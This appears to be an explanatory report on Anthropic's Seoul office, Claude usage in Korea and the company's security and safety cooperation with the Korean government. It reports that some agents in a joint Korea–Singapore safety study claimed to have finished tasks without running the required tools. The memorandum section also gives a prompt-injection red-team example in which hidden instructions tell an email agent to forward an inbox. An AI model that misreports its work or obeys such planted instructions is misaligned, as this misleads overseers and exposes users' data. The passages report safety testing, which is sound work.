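# Anthropic's Seoul office and its entry into the South Korean market

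## How Anthropic came to open an office in Seoul

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, analyse documents and write software. Individuals can subscribe to Claude, but Anthropic focuses on selling it to businesses.

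Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 17 June 2026. By then, several of South Korea's largest companies were customers, and the government wanted to make the country one of the world's three leading AI powers. Other Koreans worried about relying on a foreign supplier, and could cite a US government order that had led Anthropic to suspend two new models days before the opening. Preparations for the office had taken more than a year, and it opened later than Anthropic had planned.

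### A company before an office

Anthropic first publicly signaled the plan in March 2025 at its *Seoul Builder Summit*, the company's first event in Korea, which it held with the Korean startup Coxwave. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of revenue, told the audience that the company would make its first full-scale investment in Asia-Pacific that year and planned to open a Korean branch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'OpenAI Rival' Anthropic Enters Korea... Establishes Anthropic Korea*, Anthropic finished registering a Korean subsidiary on 28 July 2025. Its main rival, OpenAI, had set up a Korean corporation in May and had started recruiting for it.

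The subsidiary had existed for almost three months when Anthropic (2025) announced on 23 October 2025 that it would open an office in Seoul "in early 2026". The company called it its third in Asia-Pacific, after Tokyo and Bengaluru. Some reports, such as MLex's *Anthropic to open office in Seoul, third one in Asia Pacific* (2025), date the announcement to Friday 24 October. MLex, a regulatory news service, published its summary at 03:20 GMT that day, when it was still Thursday evening in San Francisco, so both dates fit the same announcement.

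Anthropic attributed the move to its growth in the region, where its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen more than tenfold in twelve months. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said that a local presence would let the company work more closely with Korean businesses and support them better. Anthropic also promised a "comprehensive local team" and close alignment with the government's AI strategy. It had not yet named anyone to run the office.

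### Ben Mann's visit in November 2025

Two weeks later, on 5 November 2025, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann repeated the plan in person to Lim Mun-yeong, standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates Korean AI policy. The committee announced the meeting the same day, and The Asia Business Daily reported the committee's account of the conversation in *National AI Strategy Committee’s Vice Chairman Lim Munyoung Meets Anthropic Co-founder*.

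Committee officials described the government's AI Action Plan and their progress on it. The two sides then discussed Anthropic's approach to safety, its plans for the Korean market and possible cooperation. Mann called Korea a key market, among the top five globally for use of Claude, and said that Anthropic would open an office there in early 2026, after Japan and India. He hoped the company could help AI spread responsibly and make Korean startups and larger firms more competitive abroad. Lim answered that "we must also manage the risks" of more advanced models. He praised Anthropic's work on safety, which he linked to the government's own aims, and said he hoped the new office would lead to continued cooperation.

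This account comes from the host of a courtesy meeting, and neither man committed to much. Mann's most specific statement was the opening date, which Anthropic later missed.

Mann probably met Lim on 5 November 2025, though some accounts place the meeting in February 2026. Mann spoke at the meeting of "early 2026" as still some way off, and KoreaTechDesk, a startup news site, reported him on stage in Seoul on 6 November. There is no sign that he visited again in February. Dario Amodei met Korea's science minister that month, and the two meetings are easy to confuse.

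The event on 6 November drew more than 150 Korean developers, founders and executives. Anthropic held it with the investment firms Altos Ventures and Saehan Venture Capital. Mann talked about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and checking software, and about the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. Managers from the Korean companies behind Toss, a finance app, and Karrot, a second-hand marketplace, described how their teams were adopting both. KoreaTechDesk's report of the evening is useful on who was there, but it wrongly presented the Seoul office as already launched and as Anthropic's first in Asia-Pacific.

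### Third on the list, fourth to open

Anthropic numbered its Asia-Pacific offices in the order it announced them. In its October statement, Anthropic mentioned "new offices in Tokyo and Bengaluru", although Bengaluru was not yet open. When the Tokyo office opened, Anthropic promised to bring the same approach to Seoul and Bengaluru "over the coming months". The Bengaluru office opened next, and Anthropic described it at the opening as its second in Asia.

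Seoul was due to open next, but Sydney opened first. In March 2026, Anthropic announced the Sydney office and described it as "our fourth office in Asia-Pacific, alongside Tokyo, Bengaluru, and Seoul", which readers could easily take to mean that the Seoul office was already open. w.media's *Anthropic opens Sydney office as it explores AI infrastructure expansion* (2026) listed Seoul among the company's "existing sites" three months before it opened. Anthropic opened the Sydney office in the week of 27 April and said that this came "just ahead of Seoul" (Anthropic, 2026).

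Anthropic gave no reason for missing its "early 2026" target, either when it appointed a head for Korea or when it opened the office. Sydney went from announcement to opening in about seven weeks, so a general slowdown in Anthropic's Asian expansion does not explain the delay. Recruitment might explain it, because Tokyo, Bengaluru and Sydney each had a named local head by the time they opened, while Seoul had none until late May and opened within about three weeks of the appointment. But Anthropic could equally have timed the appointment to suit an opening date it had already chosen.

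### KiYoung Choi and the opening

Anthropic named KiYoung Choi as Representative Director of Korea on 26 May 2026. In a Korean company the representative director is the officer who acts for it in law, so the post carries more formal weight than that of a regional sales manager. Choi had spent more than three decades running technology businesses in Korea and the wider region. He came from Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyses corporate data, where he was general manager for Korea. Before that he had held country leadership roles at Google Cloud, Adobe, Autodesk and Microsoft. (Theo Hourmouzis, whom Anthropic chose to run Sydney, also came from Snowflake.)

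Choi has made his career selling American business software to large Korean companies, and Anthropic hired him to do much the same. His main task is what the company calls go-to-market strategy, which means deciding which customers to pursue and how to sell to them. Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's business outside the United States, said Choi would build the team and the local partnerships.

Choi had been in the job for about two weeks when the office opened. Anthropic held events for developers and customers in the days around the opening. On 16 June its heads of platform engineering and of product met developers at Naver, which runs Korea's largest web portal and builds its own AI models. Shin (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Ahead of Its Korean Subsidiary Launch, Engages in Technology Exchange* that between 100 and 200 people attended in person and more watched online. The same day, more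 than 100 Korean founders and developers attended a workshop that Anthropic ran with BASS Ventures, an investment firm.

Anthropic then officially opened the office on Wednesday 17 June 2026, with a press conference at the Conrad hotel. Nam (2026), in *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*, reported that Anthropic also held a closed meeting that day to explain its business plans to managers from major Korean companies. Choi told reporters that the office showed Anthropic's commitment to working long term with Korean partners. Ciauri said that Anthropic and the Korean government, which had passed a general law on AI, shared a philosophy on safety. Anthropic also announced a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation, with the Ministry of Science and ICT.

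Tom Brown, another founder and the executive responsible for Anthropic's computing, had planned to come but was absent. The ZDNet Korea journalist 이 (2026), in *[종합] 앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동…"수출통제 곧 해결"* reported that the company had sent him to Washington to deal with the US order behind the suspension of the two models.

### What the office is

In law, Anthropic's presence in Korea is Anthropic Korea Limited Company, the subsidiary it registered in July 2025. A limited company is a legal person in its own right, and its parent normally risks only the capital it has put in. A branch, the word Jensen used in March 2025, would have been part of the American company itself. The Asia Business Daily listed the purposes that Anthropic entered in the register:

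- selling and licensing AI software, services and products
- helping customers to install AI technology, and advising them on it
- protecting and managing intellectual property in AI
- "value-added telecommunications", the category into which Korean law puts most online services, and the sale of telecommunications services

The registered purposes do not include research or running data centres. The company can amend them to add either activity later, but the original list shows what Anthropic had in mind when it set the company up.

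Ciauri gave a broader description at the opening, saying that Anthropic would build a dedicated team in Seoul for commercial, technical, policy and operations work, and that the team would grow quickly. The commercial staff find customers and look after the firms that resell Claude or build systems around it. Anthropic has said less about the other three groups. When it appointed Choi, it said that the Korean team would also work with government and research institutions and support developers, which gives some idea of the policy and technical work.

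Anthropic has not said how many people work in the Seoul office. In its opening statement, Anthropic (2026) wrote only that the office was "open and hiring across a range of roles". The company as a whole had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. The statement did not include a street address. The press conference took place at the Conrad, in the Yeouido business district, but nothing suggests that the office is in the same building.

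Job advertisements give a better idea of what the staff were doing by late August. On 28 August, 이 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 韓 B2B 공략 속도…리셀러·SI 채널 키운다*, described three sales vacancies in Seoul, for a sales director for large companies, an account executive for retail and consumer goods firms, and a manager for channel partners, the outside firms through which Anthropic sells. The channel manager would negotiate contracts with those partners, train them, answer their billing questions, meet quarterly revenue targets, and settle conflicts when a partner and Anthropic's own sales staff pursued the same customer. Anthropic told applicants that many of the processes for running such a channel in Korea did not yet exist, and that building them would take up much of the first year. Ten weeks after the opening, the sales operation was still at an early stage, even though Anthropic already had large Korean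 customers. Three advertisements are too few to show how the whole team's work was divided.

Anthropic opened its other offices in the region in a similar way. At each opening it presented local customers and invited job applications, and in most places it had an agreement with the government or a public body. In Tokyo, Amodei met the prime minister and signed a cooperation agreement with the Japan AI Safety Institute. The Sydney office opened soon after Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Australian government. The Bengaluru opening had more technical content than the others. Anthropic described a company-wide effort to improve Claude in ten Indian languages and promised customers help from its own specialists in designing and building systems. The nearest Korean equivalent is a plan to test the safety of Anthropic's models in Korean with the Korea AI Safety Institute, the public body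 that examines AI models for risks.

### Neither a laboratory nor a data centre

An AI company can open a local office, a research laboratory or a data centre in a country. A local office holds people who sell, advise customers and talk to officials. A research laboratory employs scientists who develop and study models, and a data centre houses the computers that train models or run them to produce answers. Opening an office does not bring the other two. A question typed into Claude in Seoul can go to computers abroad whether or not Anthropic has staff in the city.

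Anthropic has opened the office it promised Korea, but it has not promised a laboratory of its own there. Its main offer to Korean researchers is access to Claude for up to 60 people affiliated with the National AI Research Lab, a consortium that includes KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University and POSTECH. They can use it to study subjects including AI safety and model evaluation.

The company has been vaguer about data centres. At the opening, Choi said that it was considering local infrastructure and options for data residency, meaning a guarantee that customers' data stays in the country. President Lee Jae Myung met Amodei in San Francisco on 24 July 2026, asked for investment and called Korea the ideal partner for a key Anthropic hub in Asia, the Financial News reporter Choi (2026) wrote in *President Lee's first U.S. stop is a big tech sales pitch*. Amodei replied that Anthropic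 planned to work with Korean memory-chip makers, which had invested in it, on data centres and in other areas. He did not name a site or sum, or say that the data centres would be in Korea.

Amodei also attended the San Francisco AI Summit that day. Afterwards, Lee's policy chief announced that Korean and foreign companies had agreed to pursue joint projects, including some in AI data centres. Nguyen (2026) attributed none of these projects to Anthropic in *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*, an account on the presidential office's website.

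The most definite plan came on 27 August, when Choi said that Anthropic intended to offer two recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, from the Seoul data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. At the time, Korean customers could get only a much older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from those centres. With the newer models there, a Korean bank could use them to process its data without sending it abroad.

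## Why Anthropic says Korea matters, and what the usage figures show

Anthropic believes Korea will be a large and demanding market, and has based its plans there on that belief, including its plan to offer newer models from Amazon's Seoul data centres. Its executives say Koreans already use Claude heavily, Korean programmers adopted Claude Code early, and big Korean companies are ready to buy. They also cite the country's chip industry and its general law on AI.

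### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's best argument that Korea matters is that Claude use there is high both in total and per person. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, first compared countries in September 2025. The United States, India, Brazil, Japan and Korea had the most use in total, while Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Korea had the most for their working-age populations. Korea was the only country on both lists. India has high total use but little per person, and Singapore has heavy use per person but a small population.

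Income explains part of this. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head tended to have about 0.7% more Claude use per person. But Korea ranked above Canada, which is considerably richer per head, so Koreans seem to have used Claude more than their incomes alone would predict.

Anthropic first made the argument about programmers in October 2025, when it announced the office. Weekly Claude Code users in Korea had grown sixfold in four months, and the most active Claude Code user in the world was a Korean software engineer. The number of Asia-Pacific business customers worth more than $100,000 annually to the company had also grown eightfold in a year. By the time the office opened, Naver and companies in the Samsung, LG and Hanwha groups were using Claude.

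According to 이's report from the opening press conference, Choi described Korea as one of the few countries with a comprehensive AI law, with a government that wants it among the top three AI powers by 2030, and with companies that make everything from memory chips to computing hardware. These national characteristics are weaker reasons for opening a sales office. Anthropic could buy Korean memory chips without selling Claude there, and an AI law gives foreign companies duties as well as clarity. But these characteristics help explain why Anthropic wants good relations with Korean officials and manufacturers.

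### How Choi sets Anthropic apart from OpenAI

OpenAI had run a Korean subsidiary for about a year by then, and reporters asked what made Anthropic different. Choi said Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to have focused on safety and business customers since its early days.

The claim holds up only if it refers to combining safety with a focus on business customers. OpenAI was founded in 2015 with safe AI as part of its stated purpose, and it has sold a version of ChatGPT to companies since 2023. But it began as a non-profit laboratory and became famous through a consumer product, so Anthropic can fairly claim to have combined the two earlier. 유 (2026) similarly wrote in *'오픈AI 대항마' 앤트로픽이 한국을 전진기지로 선택한 이유* that ChatGPT grew mainly through consumers, while Anthropic pursued developers and firms.

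OpenAI's biggest advantage in Korea is its reach. ChatGPT had 18.76 million monthly users on Korean phones in October 2026, more than a third of the population. On an average weekday, 6.78 million people opened it, about fourteen times as many as opened Claude. Many of them were presumably at work, so the difference between the two products is not simply one of leisure versus office use.

### How the usage index works

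Anthropic bases its claims about use per person on its usage index, which divides a country's share of all use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that use is in line with population. A country with 0.7% of the world's working-age people and 2.45% of Claude.ai use would score 3.5, meaning that its use is three and a half times what would be expected from its working-age population.

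Both parts of the calculation are shares, so the index shows a country's use relative to the rest of the world and doesn't show absolute growth. If use doubled both in the example country and worldwide, the score would stay at 3.5. If the country's use doubled while world use tripled, the score would fall to about 2.3.

The index also covers only part of Anthropic's business. It does not count use of Claude through cloud providers, such as at Hanwha Solutions, which gives its employees Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic opened the Seoul office largely to win customers like this, and the index is a poor guide to how many Anthropic has.

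### From fifth place to twelfth

When Anthropic appointed Choi in May 2026, it put Korean use at more than 3.5 times the expected rate. The figure came from the edition of the Economic Index that Anthropic published in March, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 서울 사무소 공식 출범…네이버·넥슨·LG CNS 등과 전방위 협력*. At the press conference in June, Anthropic added that Korea ranked 12th of 116 countries for use per person. (정 gives the number of countries as 166, but 이 and SBS Star's *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls* both have 116, so 166 is probably a slip.)

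Eight months earlier, Anthropic had ranked Korea in the top five both in total and per person. The two statements are easy to confuse, partly because Anthropic, in its opening statement, described Korea as "among the top dozen countries in the world for Claude.ai use" without specifying use per person.

Korea shows no sign of a fall in total use. The January 2026 edition of the index, which used data from November 2025, still listed Korea among the top five countries, with Britain in Brazil's former place (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's later statements about the Seoul office do not give a new rank for total use.

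The rankings for use per person are comparable because Anthropic used the same index both times, and Korea fell from fifth to twelfth. Some of the drop could come from changes in which countries qualified. A small, rich country can score very high with few users, and a few such countries entering the ranking would push Korea down. If new entrants don't explain the drop, several countries overtook Korea in about half a year.

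Korea's score probably changed much less than its rank. In the full September report, Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6 and Canada 2.9, and Korea ranked between them. Korea's score in March was just over 3.5, so its share of world use had risen or fallen by no more than about a quarter since September. Koreans were almost certainly using Claude much more than before, as were people in other countries.

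This is hard to reconcile with Chris Ciauri's description of Korea at the opening as one of the fastest-growing markets in the world. Ciauri, Anthropic's international head, may have been referring to sales, or to the months after March. He also predicted that Korea would soon rank in the single digits for use per person, which would require it to pass at least three countries.

Anthropic describes Korean use of Claude as concentrated in technical and creative work. Heavy technical use does not by itself set Korea apart, because software development was the most common use in every country Anthropic tracked in the September 2025 data. Korea may lean further that way than other countries do, but the announcements give no percentages to show whether it does.

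### Sixfold growth in Claude Code

A sixfold rise in weekly users over four months is growth of about 57% a month, which is very fast for any product. But Anthropic did not disclose the starting number. The rise could have been from 500 people to 3,000, which would be a small group of enthusiasts, or from 50,000 to 300,000, which would be a substantial part of a national software industry.

Other statements from the same week do little to narrow the range. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, told Reuters that a quarter of all Claude Code use took place in Asia, but that includes India and Japan, and he did not give Korea's share. The claim about the world's most active user concerns only one person. Anthropic's statement on the office opening eight months later, in June 2026, is a little more helpful. Anthropic wrote that thousands of engineers at one employer, Naver, were using Claude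 Code, though this was after Naver had given the tool to its whole engineering organisation.

### How many Koreans use Claude

Two Korean data companies, IGAWorks and WiseApp Retail, estimate how many people open each AI app on their phones. Neither gets its numbers from Anthropic. IGAWorks also estimates what Koreans pay by credit and debit card.

| Estimate for Korea, 2026 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
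|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly app users, August (IGAWorks) | 17.1 million | 1.5 million | not in the top five |
| Monthly app users, September (WiseApp Retail) | 24.7 million | 4.04 million | 9.87 million |
| Monthly app users, October (IGAWorks) | 18.76 million | about 2.1 million | not reported |
| New installations, August (IGAWorks) | 647,000 | 287,000 | 205,000 |
| Card payments, October (IGAWorks) | 70.9 billion won | 108.6 billion won | not reported |
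| People paying by card, October (IGAWorks) | 788,000 | 684,000 | not reported |

WiseApp's and IGAWorks's estimates of Claude's audience differ by a factor of about two. Both companies sample phone users and leave out people who use AI only in a web browser on a computer. That omission probably matters more for Claude, since so much of its use is for work. ChatGPT has about six times as many users as Claude by WiseApp's estimate and nine times as many by IGAWorks's.

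Claude's rank among the AI apps depends on how Gemini's users are counted, but third is a safer description than second. 주 (2026), in *국내 AI앱 1위는 챗GPT…추격하는 2위는*, reported that Claude had been second in IGAWorks's monthly ranking since June. But many people reach Gemini through Google's main app, and IGAWorks warns that its Gemini figure may differ from actual use. In WiseApp's ranking, reported in ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026), Gemini is second, with more than twice as many users as Claude.

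최 (2026), in *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑*, reported that Claude's monthly app users in Korea rose fifteenfold in the year to October 2026, from about 140,000, while ChatGPT's rose by 44%. So when Anthropic announced in October 2025 that Korea was a top-five country for Claude, fewer than one Korean in 300 was using the app monthly. Browser users would raise the total, but Claude was still a niche product in Korea when Anthropic decided to open an office there.

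ChatGPT had reached a new high by October, although in August *한국인이 쓰는 AI 지형 변화…챗GPT 이어 클로드 부상* (이, 2026) had described its growth as slowing after a peak in June. In October, its users were spending an average of 163 minutes a month in the app, compared with 111 minutes for Claude's users.

In October, three out of four Koreans who used Claude also used ChatGPT, and the share of ChatGPT users who also used Claude had risen from 0.9% to 8.2% in a year. Claude's number of daily users falls by 18% at weekends, twice the drop for ChatGPT, which fits Anthropic's description of Claude as a tool people use mainly for work.

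### What Koreans pay

Anthropic does much better when measured by spending. Korean card payments to Anthropic first exceeded those to OpenAI in March 2026, reaching 49.5 billion won. By October they had more than doubled, to about one and a half times OpenAI's, according to IGAWorks data reported in 이 (2026), *앤트로픽, 韓 AI 유료 시장서 두각…카드 결제액 오픈AI 1.5배*. In a separate estimate cited in 유 (2026), *한국인이 많이 쓰는 AI앱 1위는 챗GPT인데…2위는 의외로 '이것'*, the data service Hankyung Aicel found that Claude took 53.3% of Korean spending on generative AI in the second quarter, ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini.

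OpenAI still has more paying customers, but Anthropic collects more money because each of its customers spends more, about 159,000 won in October compared with 90,000 won for OpenAI's. Spending per customer rose faster over the year at OpenAI (64%) than at Anthropic (39%), but the gap still widened from roughly 60,000 won to 69,000 won because OpenAI started from a much lower figure.

An average of 159,000 won is high for a personal subscription. 이데일리's *생성형 AI 유료 구독, 월평균 3만6000원 쓴다”…40대 지출 '최대'* (2026) reports on a survey in which Koreans who paid for generative AI said they spent about 36,000 won a month on average. The most likely explanation is that much of Anthropic's card income comes from programmers on expensive plans and from companies. IGAWorks includes corporate cards in its sample, and one of these can pay for a whole team. If this explanation is right, the payments are better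 evidence for Anthropic's claim to be strong among professionals than any of its own statistics.

IGAWorks scales up its card data from a sample of 20% to 23% of Korean card spending, and leaves out cash and the mobile payment services that many Koreans use. Not all payment measures put Anthropic first. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, looked only at AI apps on Apple devices in Korea from January to early June 2026 and placed Claude second by revenue, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 '클로드' 성장세, 韓 AI 앱 매출 2위⋯챗GPT 추격*. That period began before Anthropic overtook OpenAI in card payments, and programmers and companies have little reason to buy Claude through a phone.

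### The missing figure

Anthropic's three main announcements about its Seoul office gave ranks, multiples and regional totals, but did not disclose its Korean revenue. Card payments are the nearest substitute, but they can miss sales to large companies, which may be the most valuable part of the business. Large companies typically pay for software by invoice, or through a cloud provider or reseller. A contract to supply a whole business group could be worth as much as many thousands of individual subscriptions. Without knowing what these contracts are worth, outsiders cannot tell how Korea compares with Japan or India as a source of income, or whether it is the key market that Ben Mann described to Korean officials.

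Company-wide figures show how fast Anthropic was growing when it expanded into Korea, but they don't separate out its Korean business. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $87 million at the start of 2024 and over $5 billion in August 2025, as the company reported when it appointed Ciauri. Smith put it at nearly $7 billion in the week of the Seoul announcement. It reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and passed $65 billion in July, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Run-rate revenue therefore grew almost sevenfold between the announcement and May, the month before the office opened, so a Korean business that only kept pace with the whole company would also have grown very fast.

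## Why the Korean government wants to work with Anthropic

Anthropic went to Korea for customers, while the Korean government hoped the company would invest in the country, warn it about dangerous software flaws and help it test AI models in Korean. The need for warnings became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws at an expert level. By the end of June, a Korean agency had gained and then lost access to Mythos, and the science ministry had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic.

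### A place in the top three

The government wants Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. With the United States and China well ahead, this means aiming for third place. When the National AI Strategy Committee began work in September 2025, it named twelve areas for action towards this goal, including computing infrastructure, AI models, skilled workers, regulation, and the use of AI in industry, government and defence. It was still drafting the resulting AI Action Plan when Ben Mann visited its vice chairman that November. The committee and the science ministry issued the finished plan, which covers 2026 to 2028, in February 2026.

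An American company can help with only part of this. If Korean factories and ministries use Claude well, Korea makes progress on adoption but does not gain a model of its own. The government supports Korean models through a separate programme. President Lee Jae Myung presented the relationship as an exchange when he met Dario Amodei in July 2026. According to the Financial News reporter Choi, Lee argued that Mythos had proved the strength of Anthropic's models and that they would combine well with Korea's chips, data centres and large consumer market.

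Officials also feel short of time. Lee Do-gyu, who heads information and communications policy at the science ministry, said in June that the next two to three years would determine who dominates the global AI market (김, 2026, *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*).

The government also wants a say in international AI rules. Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, and officials present it as the second comprehensive AI law after the European Union's. A ministry official told DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, that global companies were very interested in how Korea would apply it. The ministry asked Anthropic to share its experience. This suits Anthropic too, since advising a government on a new law gives a company some chance to influence how strictly officials apply it.

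### Early warning of software flaws

A model that finds flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The head of the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body, made this point to a parliamentary audit in October 2026. He said Mythos had shown that AI-driven hacking could become a reality and had also given an idea of what AI-based defence might look like (방, 2026, *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"*).

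Timing matters because software makers normally keep a flaw secret until they can publish a fix. Attackers can then study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack anyone who has not yet installed it. A government that hears about the flaw a few days before the fix is published can look for affected systems and have staff ready to update them. Capable AI models make this early notice more valuable because they can find more flaws and help attackers exploit published ones sooner. But each additional person who knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely, so Anthropic and the software makers have good reason to tell few people.

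### Why Korea wants its own tests

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of the state-run Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. It tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. Its account of this work, published in May, listed the models and the kinds of test but gave no results. ZDNet Korea reported that some Koreans had begun to question what the institute was for.

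Testing in English does not show how a model will behave in Korean. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one language and comply in another, and a tester in California may not recognise a scam message that imitates a Korean bank. Claude's command of Korean makes testing in Korean more urgent. Researchers at Seoul National University put 9,396 Korean-language questions to Korean and foreign models. *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* (서, 2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 4.7 came first in four of the seven areas tested and correctly answered 98.76% of the questions on literary passages. The researchers did not test safety, but a model that reads Korean literature this well could presumably also write convincing scam messages in Korean.

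The institute is particularly interested in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as email and databases. On 15 June 2026 it published a joint study with its Singaporean counterpart on whether agents leak data. The institutes found that agents following ordinary instructions could look up, pass on or disclose sensitive information through poor judgment. Agents that did their tasks well did not necessarily handle the data safely, and some said they had finished a task when they had not run the tools it required. The institutes replaced the models' names with letters, so readers cannot tell whether Claude was among them.

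### From New Delhi to the May roundtable

Science minister and deputy prime minister Bae Kyung-hoon met Amodei in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. They discussed AI safety and how Claude Cowork, an agent Anthropic had introduced the month before, might affect industry, according to the Asia Business Daily. Afterwards the ministry began seeking a memorandum with Anthropic. It planned to complete one once the company had appointed a head for Korea, so the memorandum was delayed when the Seoul office fell behind schedule.

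The subject of the talks changed after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model on 7 April and limited access to members of a new security programme, Project Glasswing. On 28 April Bae wrote on social media that the government would look closely at joining the programme, with the AI Safety Institute in the lead. On 8 May he met Korean AI companies to discuss the risks.

Three days later, the ministry held a roundtable with Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global policy. The foreign ministry, the National Intelligence Service, the Financial Services Commission, the Financial Security Institute, KISA and the AI Safety Institute took part. The presence of the intelligence service and two financial bodies suggests that the government saw Mythos as a national security matter and was particularly worried about banks.

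DigitalToday reported that the ministry asked Anthropic to share information so that Korea could prepare before the company disclosed flaws in major systems. The ministry also proposed that Anthropic work with Korean security companies and institutions, and expressed interest in Glasswing. Anthropic did not publicly agree to any of this. The two sides said only that they would keep cooperating and hold further working-level discussions.

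Korea's chances of joining looked poor at that point. The White House reportedly opposed any expansion of Glasswing, and Britain's AI Security Institute was the only institution outside the United States with access to Mythos. Kim Myung-joo, head of the Korea AI Safety Institute, pointed out that even countries that had signed a memorandum with Anthropic, such as Japan and Canada, had not been admitted, and Korea did not yet have one.

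While Anthropic was still deciding, the ministry arranged simulated attacks using Claude Opus 4.7, which does not have Mythos's access restrictions, and planned to share the flaws they exposed with Korean experts. It also held a workshop with OpenAI on 18 May about joining OpenAI's equivalent programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which already included some Korean companies.

### How Project Glasswing works

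Through Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to look for software flaws and strengthen their defences before others can get a model of similar ability. A chip maker, for example, could have Mythos examine the software that runs its factories, and its engineers could then check the reported flaws and fix the real ones. The programme began with about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia.

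Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was expanding the programme to around 150 organisations in 15 countries (The Korea Times, 2026). The science ministry confirmed the next day that KISA had joined and had secured access to Mythos. Korea therefore joined about two weeks before it signed a memorandum, and the hurdle Kim had described did not keep it out. KISA became the member rather than the AI Safety Institute, which Bae had expected to take the lead. KISA deals with hacking incidents, so it was the more natural choice for finding and fixing flaws, while the institute's main job is to test AI models.

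Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom reportedly joined as well. The evidence is strongest for SK Telecom, which announced its own membership and early access to Mythos, according to Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative*. The other two names came from a Financial Times report. When Reuters asked, Samsung declined to comment and SK did not immediately reply, but Korean newspapers reported both chip makers as members. All four organisations are plausible choices, since Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's memory chips and SK Telecom runs a national phone network.

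The Korean members lost access to Mythos 5, the newest Mythos model, when a US government order suspended it for foreign nationals. Anthropic announced the suspension on 12 June, according to Hong (2026) in *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*. The programme continued, and in September the American security company Tanium joined and was testing Mythos 5, according to 방 (2026) in *태니엄, '글래스윙' 프로젝트 참여..."미토스5 테스트중"*.

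### The memorandum of 18 June

The ministry announced its memorandum with Anthropic on 18 June, a day after the Seoul office opened and six days after the suspension. Both sides have summarised its contents.

Under its safety provisions, the AI Safety Institute will work with Anthropic to evaluate models and autonomous agents and to build a system for verifying their safety. This includes red-team evaluation of agents, in which testers pose as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. For instance, a red team might send a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to an agent that reads a customer's email, then check whether the agent obeys.

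The two sides will also assess how safe models are when used in Korean and the risk of misuse. This is probably the most useful part for Anthropic, because the institute can supply test questions and local knowledge that the company would otherwise have to develop itself.

On cybersecurity, they agreed to analyse how AI affects attack and defence, to look for "AI vulnerabilities" in finance and other sectors, and to quickly share expertise and information on threats. The Korean phrase for "AI vulnerabilities" could mean weaknesses in banks' AI systems or weaknesses that AI finds in banks' ordinary software. The ministry's worries about Mythos suggest the second meaning, but the first would also fit the institute's work on agents.

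Anthropic described the purpose more broadly, as supporting "safe and responsible adoption of AI across the public sector". It has a commercial interest in that wording, since government bodies are potential customers. The Korean reports of the ministry's announcement focus on safety and security and do not mention public-sector adoption.

### What each side has to do

Memorandums of this kind are usually not legally binding, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that this one is. Those accounts mention no budget, deadline or minimum number of tests, and no requirement that Anthropic let the institute examine models before release or hold back a model that fails a Korean test.

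The ministry seems to have got only part of what it asked for in May. Anthropic agreed to share threat information quickly, but that could still be after a flaw has become public. Access to Mythos came through Glasswing, and the memorandum does not appear to guarantee it. Even a binding promise from Anthropic would not have overridden the US order. As far as the public accounts show, the government did not promise to buy Claude or to treat Anthropic leniently under the AI Basic Act.

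The memorandum still has some practical value. It establishes whom officials and Anthropic's staff should deal with and gives them a reason to meet, and a company that advertises its commitment to safety would be embarrassed to ignore a safety agreement. Korea also obtained wider terms than Japan. Japan's memorandum, announced in October 2025 in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), covers exchanging information and good practice on evaluating AI models, and its published summary does not mention cyber threats.

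### Similar agreements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia

Anthropic was the fourth large foreign AI company to reach an arrangement with the ministry, and its agreement was not even the only one that week. The AI Safety Institute had just signed a memorandum with OpenAI, which the ministry announced on 16 June. (ZDNet Korea dates the signing to 17 June.)

| Company | Korean signatory | Date | Main subjects |
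|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Science ministry | October 2025 | General cooperation on AI |
| Google DeepMind | Science ministry | April 2026 | Safety frameworks and testing methods, among others |
| OpenAI | AI Safety Institute | June 2026 | Safety evaluation in high-risk sectors, Korean-language tests, international standards |
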